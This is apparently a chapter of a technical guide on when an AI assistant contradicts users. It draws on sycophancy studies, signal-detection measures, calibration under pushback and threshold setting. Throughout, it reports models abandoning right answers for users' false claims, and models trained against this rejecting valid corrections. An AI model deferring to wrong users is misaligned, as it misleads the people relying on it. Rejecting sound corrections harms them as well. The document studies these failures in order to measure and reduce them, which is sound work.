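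The cell sizes are also specific to these tests. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, because easier datasets leave no room for improvement. Ordinary conversations probably contain far fewer questions that the user can answer and the assistant cannot.

Another difference is that users often see the assistant's answer before they form their own. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet got wrong, these raters were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, because the raters who saw Sonnet's answers did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers did not assign raters to the groups at random, so the comparison only suggests that when an assistant answers first,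 users will not raise many of the objections that would have corrected it.

People may also often accept mistaken contradictions. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If users accepted contradictions at those rates, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to only 0.61, not to 0.4 as in the earlier example with more discerning users. These participants had not committed to an answer first, so users who already hold a view would presumably be harder to mislead.

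The way the assistant presents its disagreement can reduce this problem. Jain and colleagues gave raters different kinds of help on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, and raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a designer would have to keep checking whether the method still helps.

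The four-cell test transfers easily to real disputes, and using them removes most of the differences above and saves work. Xu and colleagues calculated beforehand that they would need about 1,500 questions to detect a gain the size of the one in the fact-checking study. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one party was right on only 28% of questions, so 1,500 questions would yield about 420 informative disagreements. A designer who starts from logged disagreements can have experts mark only those, then calculate the assistant's share of wins at each confidence level and within each topic.

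## Testing what the model does when users push back

In the studies above, people and models mostly answered separately. When a real user objects during a conversation, the objection becomes part of the model's input and can change its answer, its confidence or both, even if the user gives no reason. A designer who has measured the model's confidence on questions without objections therefore still has to test what happens after users push back.

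The test needs both wrong users and right ones. For wrong users, the designer takes questions that the model answers correctly and has a simulated user state a wrong answer. For right users, the designer takes questions that the model gets wrong and has the user state the correct answer. Some users in each group should give only their answer, and others should add evidence. For the methotrexate question, the four cases look like this:

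| | Answer only | Answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong (has arthritis) | "It's 15 mg a day for five days." | The same, citing a page about choriocarcinoma |
| User is right (has choriocarcinoma) | "It's 15 mg a day for five days." | The same, mentioning the diagnosis |

The two messages in the "answer only" column are identical, so the assistant would have to ask what the drug is for. On most questions, users who are right and users who are wrong give different answers, and the model can use its knowledge of each answer. When users add evidence, the assistant has to notice that the arthritis patient's source is about another disease, which a model that gives way to anything resembling a citation would fail to do.

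In a test, right and wrong users should phrase their objections in the same way. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what users say about a model's answer from the answer they offer instead. When users named the correct answer, models fixed at least four times as many wrong answers as when users asked again or agreed with the model. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but rarely led models to fix wrong ones. If a test's wrong users only express doubt while its right users name an answer, a model can score well by adopting any answer the user names.

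### Sensitivity and criterion

Let *H* be the share of wrong users whom the assistant contradicts, and *F* the share of right users whom it contradicts. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to act, turns these shares into two numbers:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. The sensitivity *d*′ is zero if the assistant contradicts users equally often whether they are right or wrong, and it grows as the difference between the two shares increases. The criterion *c* is negative if the assistant contradicts people readily and positive if it tends to defer to them.

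An assistant that contradicts 90% of wrong users and 50% of right ones has a *d*′ of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. One that contradicts 50% of wrong users and 10% of right ones has the same *d*′ but a criterion of +0.64. The two are equally good at telling wrong users from right ones, and differ only in how readily they contradict. A test with only wrong users can't distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to contradict. The first assistant would score 90% and the second 50%, so the first would seem far better. An assistant that contradicted 90% of all users, right or wrong, would also score 90%, with a *d*′ of zero.

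The best criterion depends on how often users are wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the earlier example of 1,000 disagreements, the user was wrong in 600, and a mistaken contradiction did twice as much harm as a correct one did good. Counting each correct contradiction as a gain of 1, a model that contradicts 90% of wrong users and 50% of right ones would gain 140 overall, and one with rates of 50% and 10% would gain 220. The best rates at the same sensitivity are about 66% and 19%, which would gain 242. Perfect sensitivity would gain 600, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from distinguishing wrong users from right ones more accurately.

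These formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong users follows two normal curves with the same spread. Under that assumption, a *d*′ of 1.28 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82, and changing the threshold does not affect *d*′. Real evidence may not fit the assumption, which a designer can check by calculating *d*′ at several thresholds and seeing whether it stays roughly constant.

In a small test, the assistant may contradict every wrong user, which makes *z*(*H*) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of wrong users contradicted and one to the total number of wrong users. If the assistant contradicts all 20 of 20 wrong users, *H* becomes 20.5/21, or 0.976, and *z*(*H*) is 1.98. Small tests also give imprecise estimates.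 With 100 wrong users and 100 right ones, a measured *d*′ of 1.28 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.70. A more accurate model provides fewer cases in which the user is right. One that answers 95% of questions correctly provides only 50 such cases per 1,000 questions.

### Counting hedges

An assistant can also hedge when a user objects, by saying that it is unsure. Suppose it contradicts 50% of users who are wrong, hedges with 40% and gives way to 10%. With users who are right, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the evaluator counts hedges as giving way, the assistant contradicts 50% of wrong users and 10% of right users, and the criterion is +0.64. If the evaluator counts hedges as contradictions, those rates are 90% and 50%, and the criterion is −0.64. The same assistant can therefore look timid or argumentative depending on how hedges are counted, so an evaluator should report them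 separately.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. When users stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain", so counting only wrong answers would have missed the larger group.

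Liu and colleagues also told the models to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. This raised the share of right answers by up to 7.2 percentage points for Qwen-Plus, but not for DeepSeek or Doubao. In some settings, the instruction reduced agreement with false beliefs but also turned right answers into uncertain ones. When the models could reason first, fewer right answers became uncertain, but more uncertain answers became wrong ones that matched the user's belief. For Qwen-Plus, 56.1% of uncertain answers changed in this way.

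### Whether less sycophancy means less updating

An evaluator needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong users. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%, but these figures combine equal numbers of correct and wrong suggestions. Opus 5 could have reached 21% by accepting 40% of the correct suggestions and 2% of the wrong ones, for a *d*′ of 1.80, or by accepting 21% of each, for a *d*′ of zero.

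The averages imply that Opus 5 rejected at least about 58% of the correct suggestions, even if it rejected every wrong one. When sources were presented as trustworthy, Opus 5 accepted 27% of suggestions overall, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98% under the same condition, so it must have accepted about 95% or more of the wrong ones. Neither model's decisions would make a good override rule on their own.

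Shapira and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in simple ways. They told models not to defer to the user, and in open-weight models they also used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. The models accepted fewer suggestions from users and also fewer from trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones, as one would expect if the methods mainly made models less willing to change any answer.

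A more precise intervention had a similar side effect. Researchers found 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The model then changed its answer in 48.6% of cases after a user challenged it, down from 84.7%. To see whether useful updating had also declined, they measured how far a user's suggestion moved the log-odds of the suggested answer.

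| Model | Suggestion | Shift before | Shift after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 19.06 | 13.29 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |

Before the intervention, both models moved nearly as far toward wrong suggestions as toward correct ones. The intervention removed more of Llama's response to correct suggestions than to wrong ones, and it had the opposite effect on Qwen.

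To test whether models agree with users just to please them, Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief still moved the answers about as much as before. This makes it more likely that these models gave the user's claim too much weight as evidence, and less likely that they were being polite.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested the effects of training. The researchers measured how often four small open-weight models abandoned right answers when a user pushed back without giving evidence, and how often they corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference note. Before any training, the models gave in to pressure between 17% (Qwen3-8B) and 74% (Llama-3.2-3B) of the time on average, and corrected wrong answers 54% to 64% of the time. Correction rates fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the user presented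 the note's content as a personal belief ("I think…"). Models may therefore be less likely to correct a wrong answer when users explain something in their own words than when they paste in a document.

The researchers then trained the models to prefer keeping a right answer when a user pushed back. This often made them less likely to correct wrong answers, but not always. On EX-FEVER, a set of claims to verify, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often after the training, but it also corrected its wrong answers 53.7 points less often after seeing evidence. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6 points.

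Training on both behaviours together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The gains varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, giving in fell by 46.9 points and corrections rose by 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B, which had initially resisted pressure best, improved on both measures on only one dataset, by less than two points on each measure.

These rates cannot be used to calculate *d*′ because the wrong users only applied pressure, while the right ones always provided evidence. A model that yielded to any reference note without reading it would do well on both measures. The tests left out wrong users who gave arguments, and Shapira and colleagues found that models are weakest in that case. Llama 3.1 8B gave in 57.4% of the time when users only made a suggestion or expressed doubt, but 89.7% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

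### Overcorrection

An earlier study found that models trained only on examples of wrong users often reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer. Models trained on examples of disagreeing with false claims accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions.

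The researchers compared this with two alternatives. One was a prompt to think step by step. The other was their own method, SMART, which uses reinforcement learning to reward each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy when the user's message contained an error | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% |
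| Training to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

With the step-by-step prompt, the model agreed with almost every user. Training it to disagree made it more accurate when users were wrong but less receptive when they were right, which is mostly a change of criterion. SMART did better in both cases, so it must have improved sensitivity. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time when there was no misleading message, and SMART came close to that.

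The study does not report how many valid corrections the models accepted before training, so it is uncertain how much the training reduced that number. The users who were right also said "I am not sure", which may have made them easier to dismiss. All three models are old and small. Still, the training would have looked like a clear success from the accuracy column alone.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), a newer leaderboard with the same limitation, measures how far the support that 18 models express for a claim follows the user's apparent view. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation and GLM-5.2 scored 28. But Botas and colleagues deliberately removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a model that weighs evidence well and one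 that ignores users completely could both score zero.

Their results also suggest testing more than open objections. Every model deferred more when users gave it a task that assumed a false claim, and Fable 5's score rose to 19. A user who asks for a five-day dosing calendar implies a view about the dose without arguing for it. The designer should include such requests in the cases where the user is wrong.

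### Moving the criterion without changing sensitivity

If an assistant has good sensitivity but contradicts people too often, the ideal repair would change only the criterion. The best evidence that this is possible comes from research on tool use. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. A humidifier, for example, helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously humid one. A fixed rule determined the right answer and how strongly the situation favoured acting.

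They then steered five models toward acting and tested them on a separate benchmark of tool-calling decisions. Mistral-Small-24B called tools in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its criterion moved from +0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points because it made more mistaken calls as well as more correct ones.

In a second experiment, they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the change permanent. The criterion moved toward acting in all four, though the shift in one was just short of statistical significance. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them, but for two models the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change.

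Moving the criterion toward acting helped only trained models that had been too reluctant to act. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases for and against acting, rose by up to six points. In models that had been too eager, it usually stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, and in one case fell by about ten. When Dong and colleagues tested five models on five benchmarks, steering them toward acting lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering, accuracy fell in only one. A designer would likewise need some labelled disagreements before deciding whether to make an assistant more or less willing to contradict users.

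Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points and improved sensitivity, but the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

The same arithmetic applies to tool use and to contradicting users. Contradicting a user who is wrong is like using a tool when it helps, and contradicting one who is right is like using a tool when it doesn't. In both settings, a model can be good at telling the two cases apart and still use tools or contradict users too often or too rarely.

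The comparison with tool use is less useful for designing fixes. Whether a room is dry or wet doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, but a user's objection is evidence about who is right as well as the thing the model must decide whether to contradict. An intervention that makes the model hold its ground may therefore also make it ignore evidence, as the pruning results suggest. The same steering is also unlikely to work for disagreement. When Dong and colleagues removed the parts of their steering associated with sycophancy, refusal and engagement, more than two thirds of the effect on tool use remained in three models, so readiness to use a tool seems largely separate from readiness to disagree with a person.

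A model's criterion on the questions about rooms and tools also did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. An assistant could therefore defer too much to users about medicine and too little about dates.

Some of the apparent reluctance came from a tendency to answer "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question to ask whether using the tool was a mistake, they found that this tendency explained nearly all the apparent reluctance in four of the 16 models they tested. A designer who asks a model to judge objections should therefore ask "Is the user right?" in some cases and "Is the user mistaken?" in others.

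### How an objection changes the confidence signal

If the override rule uses a confidence signal, the designer also has to know how an objection affects that signal. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then showed them advice presented as coming from another AI. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose both its answer and its stated accuracy.

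Bayes' rule determines how far a model should change its confidence in response to advice. If the model is 90% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's odds should fall from 9 to 9 ÷ (0.7/0.3), or 3.9, which lowers its confidence to 0.79. On average, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have when advice contradicted its answer. In this example, a drop that large would lower its confidence to 0.63. If the threshold for contradicting someone is 2/3, the assistant would give way when it should contradict the adviser. When advice agreed with its answer, the model moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

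The model also switched answers far too readily. It should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Confidence at which the model switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-choice question is guessing, so its advice should have had no effect.

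Those results come from conversations in which the researchers had hidden the model's first answer. When the model could see that answer, it was overconfident in it. With no advice, its confidence was 0.21 too high on average when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. With opposing advice, its confidence was 0.09 too high when the answer was visible and 0.30 too low when it was hidden.

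In an ordinary chat the model can see what it said earlier, so the two errors partly cancel. A designer shouldn't rely on this, because the balance could change with the length of the conversation or the force of the objection. The experiments presented the advice as coming from an AI. Gemma 3 12B is a small model from 2025, but GPT-4o showed both errors too.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related bias when the user did not argue with the model. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, and they were better calibrated when it was in the user's message. Sycophancy would produce the opposite bias. This bias gives the assistant's answer an unfair advantage under any rule that compares confidence in it with confidence in the user's answer. The designer can avoid this by presenting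 both answers in the user's turn.

Persuasion can also worsen calibration. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 3.1 8B a persuasive message after each of its answers and measured its confidence by the probability of the words in its next answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three sets of questions. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A rule that treated higher confidence as a sign of a better answer would have accepted those changes.

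Zhang and colleagues corrected most of this miscalibration by training a probe on both turns of the conversations. On TriviaQA, the ECE after the persuasive message fell from 26.4% to 2.3%. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200, so the probe probably improved calibration more than discrimination. All the messages were attempts at persuasion, so a probe trained on them may learn that a changed answer is usually wrong. That would be a poor assumption for an assistant whose users are often right.

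Different signals can respond to the same message in different ways. Tran followed four of them through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B:

- Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising.
- The probability of the answer's words often rose in the same turns.
- A probe trained on first answers rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one.
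- Asking the model whether its answer was true gave nearly the same result after most messages. When a user talked it into a wrong answer, however, this self-check fell by an average of 0.85.

The self-check could therefore have caught many bad concessions, at least in this model, but the probe could not have done so reliably because it seemed to track whether the model kept its answer. Testing one signal under pushback doesn't show how another will behave.

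A signal's threshold may stop working even when the signal still ranks cases well. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophantic responses to suggestions in a user's first message. On similar messages, it classified 99.4% of responses correctly. When users instead challenged an answer the model had already given, the AUROC was still 0.79, but accuracy at the old threshold was 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The scores had shifted but kept much of their order, so a new threshold could largely correct for the shift.

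### Measuring confidence before or after the user speaks

The main reason to measure the model's confidence early is that the user cannot yet have influenced it. Bui's coding agent recorded a confidence of 0.95 before it saw the complaint, so it could compare the complaint with that estimate. An early measurement also suits the odds calculation described earlier, which adjusts the model's confidence for how often such users are right. If the confidence already reflected the user's disagreement, this adjustment would count it twice.

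Early measurement is sometimes difficult because many users state their view in their first message. The designer then has to ask the model the question again without that view, and removing it can also remove facts. For example, "My oncologist put me on 15 mg a day for five days" contains both a claim about the dose and the only sign that the user has cancer.

That example is also the main argument for measuring later. Once the user mentions choriocarcinoma, the model's earlier confidence about arthritis is irrelevant. More generally, the user may know something the model doesn't, and questioning the model alone won't reveal it. Tran collected 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

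But a model that readily accepts an answer hasn't necessarily evaluated it, and Tran found that plausible wrong answers also changed many of the model's right ones. Retrieved evidence can also help or harm. On TriviaQA, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it fixed at most 12% under the main scoring method. Across four models, sentences without the answer also spoiled up to 70% of previously right answers.

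A designer can try to remove the pressure of a user's objection while keeping its evidence. After the user objects, the assistant opens a separate conversation and asks, for example, how likely it is that 15 mg a day for five days is a usual methotrexate dose for choriocarcinoma, then asks the same question about the weekly dose. Neither question reveals who holds which view or how strongly. Models' bias toward their own answers supports this design, as does the nearly perfect calibration that Kumaran and colleagues found when they hid the first answer and gave no advice. However, none of these studies tested the whole procedure on real disagreements, and a summary of the user's evidence could omit an important detail.

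The assistant would also have to recognize when a message contains evidence. Botas and colleagues used two models to screen prompts for evidence, and they agreed on 98.4% of the prompts. But the researchers had written the prompts to avoid new evidence, so each model flagged at most 1.5% of them. Agreement beyond chance was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Real objections contain evidence much more often, so a designer would need to test the screening on those.

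Recording confidence before and after the objection shows how much the user's message changed it. *BASIL* (2025) includes a control in which a third party makes the same claim as the user. If confidence falls by 0.1 when the third party disagrees and by 0.3 when the user does, with equally good grounds, the extra 0.2 is deference to the user. BASIL also compares the model's error relative to Bayes' rule with and without the user's claim, so a large change in confidence doesn't count against a model if the evidence justified it.

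The designer can then compare the early and late numbers on disagreements with known answers, separately for bare objections and for objections with evidence. The early number should do better on bare objections if those objections mostly add pressure, and the late one should do better when users supply facts. If both numbers are informative, a logistic regression like the one Yáñez and colleagues used for people and models can combine them. It should be fitted to conversations with both right and wrong users, because a regression fitted only to conversations with wrong users would give objections no weight.

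## Setting the threshold and checking the rule before use

Once a designer has a confidence signal and knows how it behaves when users object, setting up the rule takes six steps:

1. Collect disagreement cases from real conversations and have someone label who was right.
2. Split them into two parts, keeping all cases from one user in the same part.
3. Recalibrate the signal and choose the threshold on the first part.
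4. Measure the net gain on the other part, which nobody has used until then.
5. Report the results for each group as well as overall.
6. Keep labelling a sample of disagreements after release.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) follows a similar order for models that either answer a question or pass it to a person. It fits the calibration on held-out questions and reports all results on a separate test set.

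### Collecting and labelling disagreements

Searching the logs for explicit objections would miss many cases, such as when a user states a wrong dose and the assistant goes along with it. To find these cases, the designer has to ask the model the same question again without the user's view and compare the answers.

The best labels come from people who know the subject, such as pharmacists for drug doses. They need the facts of the conversation, since a detail such as the patient's diagnosis may affect which answer is right, but they should see the two answers in random order without knowing which came from the assistant. They should be able to mark either answer as right, both as wrong, or the case as "cannot tell". Two experts should label some of the same cases, because a measured accuracy of 95% means little if they disagree on one case in ten.

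A user's objection is weak evidence that the assistant was wrong, so objections are a poor way to label its contradictions as right or wrong. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. When the assistant clearly challenged something a user had stated, 20.5% of the users who replied pushed back. The rate was 19.3% when an AI judge considered the challenge correct and 23.8% when it did not. If an assistant is right in 90% of its contradictions, these rates imply that it is still right in 88% of those that users dispute. With labels from a different AI judge, the figure is 82%.

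AI judges can label every case cheaply, but Huang's two judges often disagreed about whether a challenge was correct. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge may also share the assistant's false beliefs, especially if the same developer made both models, and would then approve contradictions based on them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that treating judges' verdicts as the truth can bias an evaluation, and instead accounts for the judge's error rates in the estimate.

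In a simple version of this correction, experts label a few hundred cases to measure the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it approves 76% of the assistant's contradictions. If *x* is the share of the assistant's contradictions that are right, then 0.9*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.76, so *x* is 0.8. This corrects the average but not the individual labels, and the judge's error rates may differ between topics.

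Some disagreements, such as whether a company should enter a new market, have no answer key. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess such open-ended work. However, another panel of experts would produce different numbers, and testing each new model becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A designer therefore has no sound basis for a numerical threshold for such disagreements. The assistant can still contradict a fact the user relies on, such as the size of the market, and present the rest as a difference of judgement.

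### How many labels are enough

If the assistant was right in 90 of 100 labelled disagreements, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend this or a Bayesian interval for small tests, instead of the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval also has zero width when a model gets every question right, even though its true accuracy could be below 100%.

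A designer who wants 100 cases for each of ten groups at each of five confidence levels needs 5,000 labelled disagreements. If 5% of conversations contain a disagreement, the designer has to search 100,000 conversations to find that many. Research teams already work at that scale. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations for annotation. Expert labels are harder to get, because 5,000 of them at ten minutes each take more than 800 hours.

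The full requirement is larger, because all 5,000 cases must be used for testing and choosing the threshold requires additional ones. Conversations are also spread unevenly over groups, so a group that accounts for 2% of disagreements supplies its 500 cases only after 500,000 conversations. The designer learns less from ten disputes about the same document than from ten unrelated ones, and Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests even the usual correction for such clusters gives unreliable intervals.

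The designer often needs to know only whether accuracy in a cell is above the threshold. If the assistant was right in 18 of 20 cases, the interval is about 70% to 97%, which is entirely above a threshold of 2/3. A cell with 70% accuracy would need about 770 cases to show that it is above the threshold. But the decision matters little there, because contradicting those users gains only 0.1 per case with the penalties used so far. So it makes sense to label a small batch in every cell and add more only where the result is both unclear and important.

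### Costs or a fitted threshold

A designer who knows how harmful each kind of mistake is can calculate the threshold directly, as explained earlier. This works if confidence is calibrated near the threshold, even if it is badly off elsewhere.

The alternative is to fit the threshold to the labelled cases. The designer sorts them from the highest confidence to the lowest, adds 1 for each case the assistant got right, subtracts 2 for each it got wrong, and sets the threshold where the running total peaks. Here is an example with ten cases:

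| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The total peaks at 4, so the threshold belongs between 0.71 and 0.77. Fitting the threshold this way requires only a good ranking, and would select the same seven cases if every number were 0.2 lower. But the result can depend on very few cases: if the assistant had been wrong at 0.84, the threshold would rise to about 0.9. The peak also overstates future gains, because the designer chose the best of ten totals after seeing them all.

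*Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares both methods on a task in which a model either sorts a short request by intent or passes it to a person. When a wrong decision cost as much as ten human reviews, the threshold calculated from costs was 0.9. For Jev, a fairly well calibrated commercial model, the average cost with this threshold was 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 with a fitted threshold. For one version of Laya, an open model, the cost was 0.99 before recalibration and 0.79 after. Having a person review every request would cost 1, so without recalibration the model saved almost nothing.

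When a wrong decision was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews, fitting the threshold became risky because the fit relied on a handful of errors. For a version of Laya trained on these requests, the fitted threshold gave an average loss of 0.90 per request on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold calculated from the losses assigned to wrong decisions and reviews.

Calibration also makes later changes easier. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, points out that a signal calibrated once can be used with any relative weighting of the two kinds of error. A designer with a calibrated signal can therefore raise the threshold for medical questions without new labels, while one with a fitted threshold has to refit it for each new weighting and whenever users, topics or the model change. Calibration needs a new check when the model changes, but may not need one when the mix of topics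 changes, if the signal is calibrated within each topic.

Even small calibration errors can make an extreme threshold unreliable. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss when confidence may be off by a known amount, and finds that thresholds near 0 and 1 require the most caution. With a threshold of 0.98 and a possible error of five points, an answer given with confidence 1 might be right only 95% of the time. On a scale where *g* + *l* = 1, contradicting the user could then lose 0.03 on average, while giving way could lose at most 0.02, so an assistant that minimizes its worst possible loss would never contradict the user in this case.

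For most rules, a reasonable default is to set the threshold by how harmful each kind of error is, apply it to a recalibrated signal, and use the fitted threshold as a check. If the two thresholds are far apart, either confidence is miscalibrated in that range or the designer has too few cases to fit a threshold reliably.

### Promising a minimum accuracy

A hospital might require that at least 95% of an assistant's contradictions be correct. If it chooses the lowest threshold at which 95% of the labelled contradictions were right, true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it, because measured accuracy only just reaches the target there. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that thresholds chosen this way missed their target in 39% to 53% of simulated samples, wherever the target was high enough to affect the choice.

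A method called Learn then Test is safer. It starts with the highest threshold and works down. At each step it calculates the probability that a model that only just met the target would get at least as many answers right, and it stops once that probability exceeds 5%. Thresholds chosen this way missed the target in at most 3.2% of samples, but the model acts less often. With a target of 99%, Jev decided 338 of 1,000 Portuguese requests on its own, compared with 848 under the obvious method.

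Even a perfect record supports a target only if it includes enough cases. In a Bayesian version of the test, 58 correct contradictions with no errors are enough for a target of 95%, but a target of 99% requires 298.

A promise of this kind should not replace the threshold calculated from gains and losses. With the same gains and losses as before, if the designer lowers the threshold until exactly two thirds of all contradictions are right, the total gain only equals the total loss. The least confident contradiction, not just the average one, has to meet the threshold of 2/3.

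### Testing by group

A certified threshold's guarantee holds only for cases like those used to set the threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that when a threshold for Jev was set on English requests, its 95% guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests that a single threshold on the highest option's probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

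A threshold can fail to keep errors within a set limit when the proportions of question types change, even if no new types appear. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set an error limit of 10% for three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

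Separate thresholds for each difficulty level were much stricter. In tests without a shift, they kept the two more accurate models within the limit in all 500 trials, while a single threshold failed in about one trial in ten. But Qwen3-4B then answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. A small group may also have too few answers to qualify for any threshold. With a 10% error limit and a 5% allowed chance of failure, a group needs at least 29 answers without an error. If five groups split that 5% equally, each needs at least 44.

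The designer of an override rule should report its net gain in each group as well as its accuracy. In groups too small to test, the assistant can explain its view without insisting on it.

### Three responses instead of two

The assistant can take a middle course between contradicting the user and giving way by saying that the answers differ and giving its reasons. In the methotrexate conversation, it might reply that the weekly schedule is for arthritis and that daily courses are used in some cancer treatments.

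This response deserves its own zone only if it treats right and wrong users differently. Compared with a flat contradiction, suppose it persuades half as many of the users who are wrong, but only a quarter as many of those who are right, because they can see that the reasons don't apply to them. The gain is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.5 instead of 2. If exactly one of the two is right, the expected values are:

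| Chance that the assistant is right | Contradict | Give reasons | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

The assistant should give way when the probability that the user is wrong is below 0.5, give reasons when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and contradict the user when it is above 0.75. If giving reasons persuaded half as many users as contradicting them, both among those who are right and among those who are wrong, its value would always be half that of contradicting. It would never be the best choice, and the middle zone would disappear. A designer therefore has to test whether the milder reply reduces persuasion more among users who are right than among users who are wrong.

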